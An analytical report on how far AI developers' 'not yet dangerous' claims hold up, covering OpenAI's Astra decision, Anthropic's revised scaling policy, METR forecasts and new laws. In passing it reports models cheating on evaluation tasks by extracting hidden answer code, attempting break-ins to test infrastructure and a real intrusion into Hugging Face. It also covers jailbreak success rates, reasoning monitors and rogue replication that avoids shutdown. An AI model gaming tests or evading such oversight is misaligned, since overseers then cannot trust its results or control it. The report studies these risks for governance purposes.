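| Releasing the model | Only if the remaining risk is medium or lower | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| If a rival is less careful | No exception | OpenAI may reduce its safeguards, under certain conditions |

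The other route to Critical, inventing and carrying out a new kind of attack, is the same in both versions.

The 2023 document gives a hypothetical example that resembles what happened later. In it, OpenAI's staff discover a better way of prompting a model and forecast that the next model will reach Critical in hacking within six months. OpenAI stops training that model until it has protections that would keep the remaining risk at High. Outside auditors then confirm that the protections are good enough before the company develops a Critical model.

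The 2025 version uses the stricter-sounding word "halt" and applies it to more models, because its definition of Critical is easier to meet. But the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified its own standard. A separate passage requires enough safeguards during development to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI also judges whether they do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, objected that the sections on safeguards do not specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

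OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it did.

### Twenty-seven days

OpenAI had already interrupted some of its work before it announced that Astra might be Critical. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, it paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, although Astra had not been involved. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls and kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold. The company's two announcements about Astra describe what followed:

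- **7 August:** OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training, with software that reads the model's written reasoning and can trigger a response to interrupt it.
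- **28 August:** The company restarted the large training run it had put on hold, after new safety and security requirements were in place.
- **1 September:** OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Some smaller experimental training runs were still on hold.
- **3 September:** OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. It had planned to limit the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers at first.

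The protections improved. In a set of attempted jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got past the model itself fell from 41 to 8.5 percent. But an attacker can try more than once, and if each attempt were independent, eight attempts would give a better-than-even chance of getting past Astra's refusals (1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51). The attacker would still have to get past OpenAI's other filters and avoid the monitoring of high-risk accounts, so this is not the chance of a successful attack.

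OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack without being asked. It gave models very hard hacking exercises that they could cheat on by breaking into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did. In 2023, OpenAI said it would need "dependable evidence" that a Critical model would not start such attacks unless someone explicitly told it to. The test result is the right kind of evidence, but it is less clear how dependable it is, because OpenAI built the test around an incident it already knew about.

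### Did OpenAI do what it had written?

Whether OpenAI broke its rule depends on when its duty to halt began. Under the strictest reading, the duty began when Astra gained the ability, even if OpenAI had not finished measuring it. In that case, OpenAI broke its rule unless it had already specified a Critical standard, because it paused only some of its work and restarted a large training run four days before it confirmed the rating. Under the most lenient reading, the duty began on 1 September, when OpenAI made its decision. By then, the company considered its protections sufficient, so it did not have to halt anything.

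OpenAI's earlier practice supports the stricter reading. It had treated several models as High, and applied the protections for that level, because it could not rule out that they had reached it. If it had done the same with Critical, it would have stopped developing Astra on 7 August and not resumed until it had a standard.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI ever specified that standard. On 1 September, it wrote that its safeguards had to prevent malicious people from using Astra for serious attacks, and detect and contain harmful actions by the model. These aims are reasonable, but OpenAI did not say how well the safeguards had to perform. Neither announcement mentions the updated framework that OpenAI had expected to publish before reaching this point.

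OpenAI seems to have followed the purpose of its framework more closely than its wording. It strengthened its protections during development and accepted some delay. But the framework's clearest promise was to halt development until OpenAI had a Critical standard, and the public record does not show that it did.

### Anthropic replaces its pause

Anthropic changed its promise before reaching its next threshold. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections in the first group. It moved stronger security, of the kind needed to keep governments from stealing a model, to the second group, and wrote of the recommendations there that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

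Two new documents partly replace the old commitment. One is a roadmap of "public goals", which Anthropic grades itself on but says are not hard commitments. The goals include finding jailbreaks more effectively than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them, and keeping central records of all its critical development work. By 2 April, Anthropic had met two of the goals, but one of those only required it to launch some ambitious security research projects.

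The other document is the risk report. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that competitors pose similar risks anyway, it must compare its protections with theirs in the report. When that argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay. It applies only to a "highly capable" model, and only if Anthropic has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". In version 3.0, "highly capable" meant able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If both conditions are met, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and will "delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this". The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant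 lead".

Anthropic also promises to delay in the opposite situation, when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, has contained the risk. It must then at least match their protections.

The two promises leave a large gap. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and a careless rival is three months behind, neither promise applies, because Anthropic does not have a clear lead and its competitors are not all careful. This is one of the more likely situations, given that OpenAI matched Claude Mythos Preview on hacking tests within weeks or months.

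### Later versions

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by 8 July 2026, when it published version 3.4. The condition for delay is unchanged, but a new passage says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which does not commit it to a pause.

The same version makes the threshold for a highly capable model harder to reach. Anthropic will not count it as crossed if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual pace but AI tools double it, the pace is unchanged and the model is below the threshold, although half of the progress depends on AI. Anthropic argues that the trend is then more likely to continue than to speed up. This is a sensible way to detect runaway acceleration, but the promise to delay depends on this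 threshold, so the promise now applies to fewer situations.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's main argument is that the risk depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also blamed the ambiguous evidence about biological weapons, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that no company could meet alone. It cited RAND's judgement that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible".

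Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives another reason, which matters more for anyone relying on a claim that AI is not yet dangerous. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required security that Anthropic could not build in time without pausing, possibly for years. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

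A promise to pause can therefore make a developer's reassurance less trustworthy. In the earlier example, a "not yet" favoured safety by 9.5 to one because the developer said it about 95 percent of safe models and only 10 percent of dangerous ones. If fear of a pause raised the second figure to 50 percent, the ratio would fall to 1.9 to one (0.95 ÷ 0.50). Removing the pause may make Anthropic's assessments more honest, but it also means that less happens when the company admits a model is dangerous.

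Two weeks before version 3.0 of its policy replaced the old one, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Under the old policy, reaching that threshold would have required Anthropic to publish a case explaining how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept a higher one, which ended an obligation that was close to coming into force. The change did not save Anthropic the work of reporting on this risk for Claude Opus 4.6, because it had already published that report voluntarily.

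### Was it a broken promise?

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the change abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and treats this as a matter of trust. In a comment quoted in a discussion of the piece on the forum LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would probably feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy. He asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty. Another participant asked where he had said so in advance.

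Before OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework, a comment on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* argued that Anthropic presented its policy in a misleading way. The commenter wrote that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic was unlikely to pause in practice.

Williams and Freund trace an escape clause in Anthropic's promise to pause back to the first version of its policy, where it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the clause to cover any developer about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protections. From then on, the promise depended on what competitors did.

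But many people had a different impression, partly because of what Anthropic's staff told them. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports hearing from employees more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast, as Odysseus had himself tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for this impression. He replies that he never saw a voluntary pause as a main goal of such policies, and that people should judge each revision on its merits instead of assuming that any loosening is dishonourable.

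That is a good defence of the new policy, but a weaker defence of how Anthropic presented the old one. If people trusted Anthropic more because they thought its commitment was binding, the company benefited from a belief it did not share. Under the scoring used for reassurances, the promise counts as "replaced" because Anthropic changed its terms before anyone could see whether it would keep them.

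Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They point out that Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They think the last was the most honest choice. They also value the risk reports because these cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they expect a report of unacceptable risk to cause much less alarm than a pause would, and they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They think it could have promised more without giving up much, for example by committing a minimum number of staff to its safety goals.

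### Competitors and the race

Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI had loosened part of its framework ten months earlier, in April 2025. It can now reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's.

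Those conditions are stricter than a general appeal to competition, and outsiders could check whether OpenAI had announced a change. But OpenAI's exception has the same weakness as Anthropic's, because either company can cite a less careful developer as a reason to do less. Google DeepMind made a looser commitment from the start. Its 2024 framework listed dangerous abilities and possible protections, but did not specify which protections went with which ability.

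In 2023, METR proposed an alternative that would have made such exceptions harder to use. A developer that continued because of its competitors would have had to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this language was too strong, because companies are likely to spend a long time unable to show either that the risk is low or that it is high.

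### Earlier protections, but no long pause

The best evidence that tripwires work is the preparation they caused. Anthropic had filters ready when its evidence about biology became unclear, and OpenAI had a reason to strengthen Astra's safeguards before release. Without the policies, both companies might have waited until someone misused a model. Nobody can test this, but Karnofsky's account of how many departments had to cooperate makes it plausible that the policies mattered.

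The policies had much less effect on whether the companies kept training and releasing models. Anthropic released Opus 4 when its protections were ready, and OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after announcing that it might be Critical. OpenAI's clearest stop, the two-week pause in some of its training, followed the break-in at Hugging Face rather than a test result. Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any leading AI company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's delay that summer is a partial exception if a few weeks count as significant.

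When a developer can no longer say its AI is "not yet" dangerous, the public can reasonably expect it to strengthen its safeguards and perhaps delay briefly, but not to stop.

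## Can forecasts put a date on a reassurance?

A forecast can add a date to a capability threshold, which alone does not show when to expect a model to reach it. One of the clearest attempts is METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published on 19 November 2025. METR concluded that OpenAI's further development of such models would pose little risk from two specific dangers over the next six months, as long as progress stayed on trend.

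The first danger was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or otherwise sets off an intelligence explosion. The second was "rogue replication", meaning AI that can fund itself and avoid shutdown. Testers had looked for this in GPT-4. METR thinks AI is unlikely to take over from humans unless it can do at least one of these, though it accepts there may be other routes.

### What METR measured

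METR based its forecast on the model's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR gives the model tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, most of which it has also paid people to do. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for two hours.

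GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The tasks it could complete four times out of five were about 30 minutes long.

### From under three hours to over thirteen

METR then projected how long the time horizon of OpenAI's models could become:

1. It resampled its data many times, each time recalculating the model's time horizon and how fast OpenAI's models had been improving. This produced a range of plausible starting points, each with a growth rate.
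2. It extended each one into the future, as if the model had existed 60 days earlier than it did. OpenAI might have been using a similarly capable model internally before the release.
3. For each future date, it took the value that 97.5 percent of the projections fell below.

METR's worst case for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. A simpler calculation shows roughly where this comes from. April was about five months away, and the 60-day head start makes it seven. If the time horizon doubled every seven months, METR's long-run estimate, it would double once and reach 5 hours 24 minutes. If it doubled every four months, the faster rate METR had seen more recently, it would reach about nine hours. The worst case is higher because it also allows for the model having been more capable in November than the best estimate.

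METR acknowledged other ways to do the projection, but believed most would give an upper limit below 20 hours. It therefore considered whether models at that level could cause either of the two dangers, and decided that they could not.

### Why 20 hours seemed too short

A model with a 20-hour time horizon still fails half the time at tasks that take a skilled programmer 20 hours, such as recreating a Flash video game by playing it. METR argued that making researchers ten times as fast would require almost complete automation of their engineering work. If checking and correcting an AI's code takes a tenth as long as writing it by hand, the work can go at most ten times as fast, even if the AI writes the code instantly.

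Rogue replication would require a model to work reliably while fraud investigators and the police tried to stop it. METR also thought that its tests made models look more capable than they were in practice. Models that could solve many one-hour programming tasks had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

METR considered 20 hours still below the danger level but did not say how far below. A model could therefore pass 20 hours without being dangerous, but METR's argument would no longer cover it. METR would also have had trouble telling when a model had passed 20 hours. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, even with an improved set of tasks.

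### What happened by the spring

The table converts the time horizons to hours. The later figures come from METR's data file, as copied in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Released | Best estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.7 | 1.3 to 5.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 | 3.3 to 13.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 | 3.1 to 12.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 | 8.5 to 55.1 |

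The best estimates for both of the later OpenAI models are less than half of METR's worst case, though the top of GPT-5.2's interval slightly exceeds it. In these estimates, METR counts a run as a failure if the model exploited a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. An AI-generated news article, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* (Smith), reports that GPT-5.4 would have a time horizon of about 13 hours if those runs counted as successes. The article is weak evidence, but even 13 hours would be just within the projection.

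However, the table leaves out GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model of the period, for which METR has no time horizon. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on the AI Security Institute's simulated network, so its time horizon may have been much longer than GPT-5.4's. METR's projection held for the OpenAI models it measured, but the hardest test would be GPT-5.5's time horizon, which nobody has published.

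Mythos Preview seems to contradict the projection. METR tested an early version in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, which is above the worst case for April. But this is not a clean test, for three reasons:

- **Another developer:** METR calculated its growth rates from OpenAI's models and applied its conclusion only to OpenAI. Anthropic made Mythos Preview.
- **Different tasks:** In January, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, removing 15 and revising 53. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55 percent as a result, although the model was the same.
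- **Few long tasks:** Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others.

The confidence interval also goes down to 8.5 hours, so Mythos Preview's true time horizon could have been below the worst case. The second reason also applies to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but there it makes METR's success more convincing, because the new tasks tended to give recent models longer time horizons.

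Still, anyone who took METR's projection as a forecast for the whole industry would probably have been wrong within four months. A forecast about one company offers limited reassurance to a government that wants to know whether any company has a dangerous model.

METR's conclusion about the dangers has held up better than its number would have if applied to Anthropic. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that its overall progress was less than twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Neither figure is close to tenfold, though the survey was informal and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

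### Working out an expiry date

METR gave its reassurance six months. The same figures can be used to work out how long it would take a model to reach 20 hours:

days = log₂(20 ÷ present time horizon) × days per doubling

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed. Going from 2.7 hours to 20 hours is a 7.4-fold increase, or 2.9 doublings. Starting from 5 hours 50 minutes, the top of METR's interval, reaching 20 hours takes 1.8 doublings. The table counts from 19 November 2025.

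| Starting point | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months | Doubling every 105 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours 42 minutes | 615 days (July 2027) | 352 days (November 2026) | 303 days (September 2026) |
| 5 hours 50 minutes | 379 days (December 2026) | 217 days (June 2026) | 187 days (May 2026) |

The last column uses hindsight. Its doubling time of 105 days falls between two estimates that METR made from its new tasks in January 2026, which were that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Nobody could have used those estimates in November, although METR already knew about the four-month rate by then.

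The dates span 14 months, even though all of them follow from one measurement of one model. An author who has to choose should prefer an early date, because testing too soon is only unnecessary work, while testing too late leaves people relying on a claim that may no longer be true. Of the dates in the table that use only what METR knew in November, the earliest is 24 June 2026.

With hindsight, the earliest date is 25 May, six days after METR's six months ran out. Allowing for a model that OpenAI had been using internally for 60 days would move it to late March. These dates are deliberately pessimistic because they combine a high starting point with fast growth, but they suggest six months was about the longest period a cautious author could have given.

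The reassurance also needed a replacement when it expired, but the next report on an OpenAI model listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* is dated 26 June 2026, 38 days after the six months ended. METR published a broader report on several developers in the meantime, but its evidence went up only to 16 March.

An expiry date also depends on which tasks the tester chooses. For mostly the same models, METR's old tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, while its new tasks gave 131 days. For a model starting at 2.7 hours, switching to the new rate would bring the expiry date forward by about 14 weeks. The starting point is uncertain too. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the measure, points out that the best models of 2025 had time horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks.

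### How good are forecasts of dangerous abilities?

METR extended a trend in test results. Others have asked people to predict when dangerous abilities will appear.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, 2024) tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models for abilities such as deception, hacking and copying themselves. It found no strong dangerous abilities, only early warning signs. It also forecast when models would do well on these tests, with dates in the second half of the 2020s. Such forecasts are a good way to support a "not yet", because they tell readers roughly when a later model might pass the tests that the current one failed. Progress in hacking during 2026 is broadly consistent with these dates, but the evidence comes from other tests. Scoring the forecasts properly would require running DeepMind's tests on newer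 models under the same conditions.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most experts thought AI would not do this until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could already match such a team on the test.

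The experts were therefore wrong by at least five years about something that happened before the study came out, so a reassurance based on their forecast would have been out of date from the start. But the forecast was about a written test, and beginners in the Cambridge laboratory trial got little measurable benefit from the best models of that summer. Passing the test may have mattered less than the experts expected.

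Their estimates of the risk of an epidemic are much harder to check. If the true annual risk is 0.3 percent, the chance of ten years without one is 97 percent, and if it is 1.5 percent, the chance is 86 percent. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore favour the lower estimate by only 1.13 to one (0.97 ÷ 0.86). The experts also thought that safeguards, including mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, could bring the risk back down to 0.4 percent. An author who wants a forecast that people can score soon should predict when AI will gain an ability, then argue separately about how dangerous that ability is.

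In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd had expected more progress than most people, but he predicted that models would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, and they had reached 94 percent by September.

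Todd's results concern revenue and mathematics, so they provide little direct evidence about when AI will be able to build a weapon or break into a network. They do suggest that an author who based an expiry date on typical expert opinion during this period would have set it too late. An author who corrects for this can also set the date too early, since events have run slower than *AI 2027* predicted.

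### Scoring ten reassurances

Someone who regularly makes reassurances could attach a probability to each one and let others score them. The usual method is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

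Suppose a company publishes ten reassurances, each meant to last six months, and two of them fail. One forecaster had put the chance of failure at 5 percent each time. The eight that held contribute 0.05² = 0.0025 each, and the two that failed contribute 0.95² = 0.9025 each:

(8 × 0.0025 + 2 × 0.9025) ÷ 10 ≈ 0.18

Another forecaster had said 20 percent each time:

(8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.16

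The second forecaster scores better, even though the first was more confident about the eight reassurances that held, because squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A company that sounds very sure of its reassurances will therefore score well only if they almost never fail.

The second forecaster still hasn't shown which reassurances to worry about. A third forecaster, who gave the two that failed a 50 percent chance of failing and the others 5 percent, would score 0.05, much better than either of the first two. Readers need forecasts like these because they show which claims to check first.

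Few of the reassurances made about AI so far can be scored this way. Dario Amodei's 2023 forecast about biological weapons had a date but no probability. The statement "We expect models to cross this threshold in the near future" has neither a date nor a probability. The British cyber agency's forecasts have both, but there are too few of them to judge the agency by.

Ten forecasts are also a small sample. If the true chance of failure were 5 percent, two or more out of ten would still fail about one time in 12, so the first forecaster might have been unlucky. If only one reassurance had failed instead of two, the first forecaster would have scored 0.09 and the second 0.10, which reverses their order. The one-in-12 figure assumes that the reassurances fail independently, but one unexpected advance could make several fail in the same month. Ten claims about models released in the same year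 may contain little more information than two or three independent ones.

### When nobody can agree on the result

If one outcome can change which forecaster looks better, it matters who decides whether a reassurance failed. METR's measurements show how hard that decision can be, even for a numerical claim.

METR reviewed 27 suspicious runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and decided the model had cheated in 14 of them. Counting those 14 as successes would have raised its time horizon only to about 3 hours 50 minutes and would not have changed METR's conclusion. Leaving out seven faulty tasks as well would have raised it to 5 hours 15 minutes, with the top of the confidence interval above 17 hours.

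Seven months later, the treatment of cheating made all the difference. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR calculated three time horizons:

| How METR treated cheating | Best estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
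| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

If someone had bet in November that no OpenAI model would reach 20 hours by the end of June, GPT-5.6 Sol would have lost them the bet under two of METR's three methods, but not under its usual one. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, so calling off the bet might have been fairest.

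There is a reasonable argument for each of the first two methods. A run in which the model cheats doesn't show that it can do the task, so counting the run as a success would be wrong. But the run doesn't show that the model can't do the task either, since it might have cheated because cheating is quicker. Leaving those runs out avoids the problem but removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative. Forecasters can at least agree on a method before the test, so nobody can choose one after seeing the result.

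METR still offered a new reassurance. It did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself. It cited other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. METR was probably right, but its evidence was weaker than in November, when it measured a model and used the trend to look ahead. In June, it needed the trend to help judge what the model could already do, and a trend is least useful for spotting a model that has departed from it.

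### When the trend breaks

METR's November forecast explicitly excluded a sudden algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power. Such exceptions can make a forecast unhelpful, but METR's are more defensible because it gave a number for the case in which nothing unusual happened and explained what might count as unusual. However, it didn't estimate how likely an unusual development was, so readers could not work out the overall chance that the reassurance would fail.

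Mythos Preview may have been such a break. Anthropic combines many tests into a single index of ability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that progress on this index became 1.86 times as fast if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. The article's author regularly forecasts AI progress and had recently written about its future pace, but "completely failed to anticipate this".

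The author then used the jump to estimate Mythos Preview's time horizon. Applying the faster rate to Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours gave 87 hours. METR's best estimate was 17.4 hours, and 87 is well above the top of its interval, although METR's tests are unreliable at that length. The author also calculated that if the time horizon kept doubling every month, it would exceed five years of human work by the end of 2026, but considered this unlikely. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend.

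A forecaster who ignored the jump would have been wrong about Mythos Preview, and one who assumed it would continue would have been wrong about Opus 4.7. The Decoder reports that METR warned against extrapolating from measurements at this length. One new model is rarely enough to show whether a trend has changed, and by the time there are several, a six-month reassurance may have expired.

The developer is likely to be the first to know of a coming break in the trend, because it knows about a better training method or a planned large increase in computing power months before outsiders can test the result. To justify its 20-hour limit, METR relied on confidential information from OpenAI and on assurances it could not verify, including that OpenAI had shared any techniques known to greatly improve the model's performance. METR said it hoped to work with developers to catch breaks in the trend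 early. Until developers agree to report them, readers can use an expiry date to judge when a reassurance is too old to trust, but the reassurance may fail before then.

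## Can law and outside review hold anyone to a reassurance?

A company that says its AI is not yet dangerous has probably broken no law if the claim was true when made but stopped being true three months later. The rules in force in December 2026 mostly punish statements that were false or misleading when made, and do much less about true statements that go out of date. Outside reviewers can fill part of this gap, but the companies under review still control what the reviewers see and some of what they publish.

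### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. It must explain in the framework how it sets and tests its capability thresholds and how it reduces catastrophic risks.

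Under SB 53, a company still decides what its framework requires, but the state can fine it for breaking its own rules. The company may also change those rules if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. The law would therefore not have stopped Anthropic from replacing its promise to pause.

The law also bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks either. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". Lawmakers added this exception while revising the bill and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final maximum is $1 million per violation.

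Suppose a large developer writes that its models cannot yet give expert-level help with making a biological weapon. If the claim turns out to be wrong, whether the developer has broken the law depends on why it was wrong.

| What happens | Does the developer breach SB 53? |
|---|---|
| In August it releases a new model that can give such help | Probably not, because the claim was true of its models in June |
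| Its own tests in June had already shown that a model could | Probably yes |
| An outsider gets the help from the June model with a better scaffold | The claim was false, but the exception applies if the developer had tested the model reasonably |
| It repeats the June claim in September, after releasing the new model | Probably yes, because this is a new statement |

The exception requires both good faith and reasonableness, so a developer that honestly believed a careless test could still be liable. How careful a developer must be is unsettled, especially once models have become too capable for the available tests. The law doesn't explicitly require a developer to correct an old statement that is still on its website. But each new model must come with a new report that summarizes the risk assessments and their results, so a careful reader could notice what has changed.

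The ban is narrower than it first appears. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also act with "no meaningful human oversight". The hackers who used Claude for most of their spying campaign in 2025 made the main decisions themselves, so the ban might not cover a false claim about how much a model helps such people. One part of the definition is better than many companies' own. It excludes dangerous information only if people can find it in a source other than an AI model of this kind, so a developer can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's gives the same answers.

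Only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties. Outsiders rarely see a company's tests, so the attorney general may depend on the company's employees to report violations. SB 53 protects employees who do so if they assess or manage these risks. A developer that redacts a required document must keep the full version for five years, which would help an investigator find out what the developer knew at the time.

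SB 53 was meant for cases like the dispute in early 2026 over whether OpenAI had skipped safeguards required by its framework. OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous. No public lawsuit under the law seems to have followed.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and amendments in March 2026 that bring it closer to California's SB 53. New York will therefore probably treat a "not yet" that was true when a developer made it much as California does. The main difference is that New York's financial regulator can write detailed rules as well as enforce the act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The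 regulator might use that power to require dates on safety claims, which California's attorney general cannot do under SB 53.

The European Union has come closest to requiring an expiry date. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

Under the code, a developer defines tiers of risk and estimates when it will first have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. OpenAI's statement in November 2025 that its models would reach High for hacking "in the near future" would hardly qualify, but an estimate such as "between January and June 2026, most likely before April" would qualify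 if OpenAI gave its reasons.

The developer must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, explaining why its risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. These are in effect ending conditions, and the developer must update the report if one of them occurs or if it has other good grounds to think the justification has been seriously weakened, such as a serious incident, new tools that make the model more capable, or better ways of testing it. For its most capable models on the market, the developer must normally send an update at least every six months.

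Six months would have been too long a wait for several of the reassurances that lapsed in 2025. Anthropic's reassurance about Claude 3.7 Sonnet and biology, for example, lasted three months. But Claude Opus 4 would have needed its own report, so the AI Office would still have learned of the change.

The public might not see a developer's full framework or reports, because the code requires developers to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A developer could also estimate that it will reach the next tier in "one to ten years", which is a range of dates but too wide to plan around. The AI Office would have to insist on a more useful estimate.

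| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | California's attorney general |
| RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | New York's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | Duties for new general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | European Commission |

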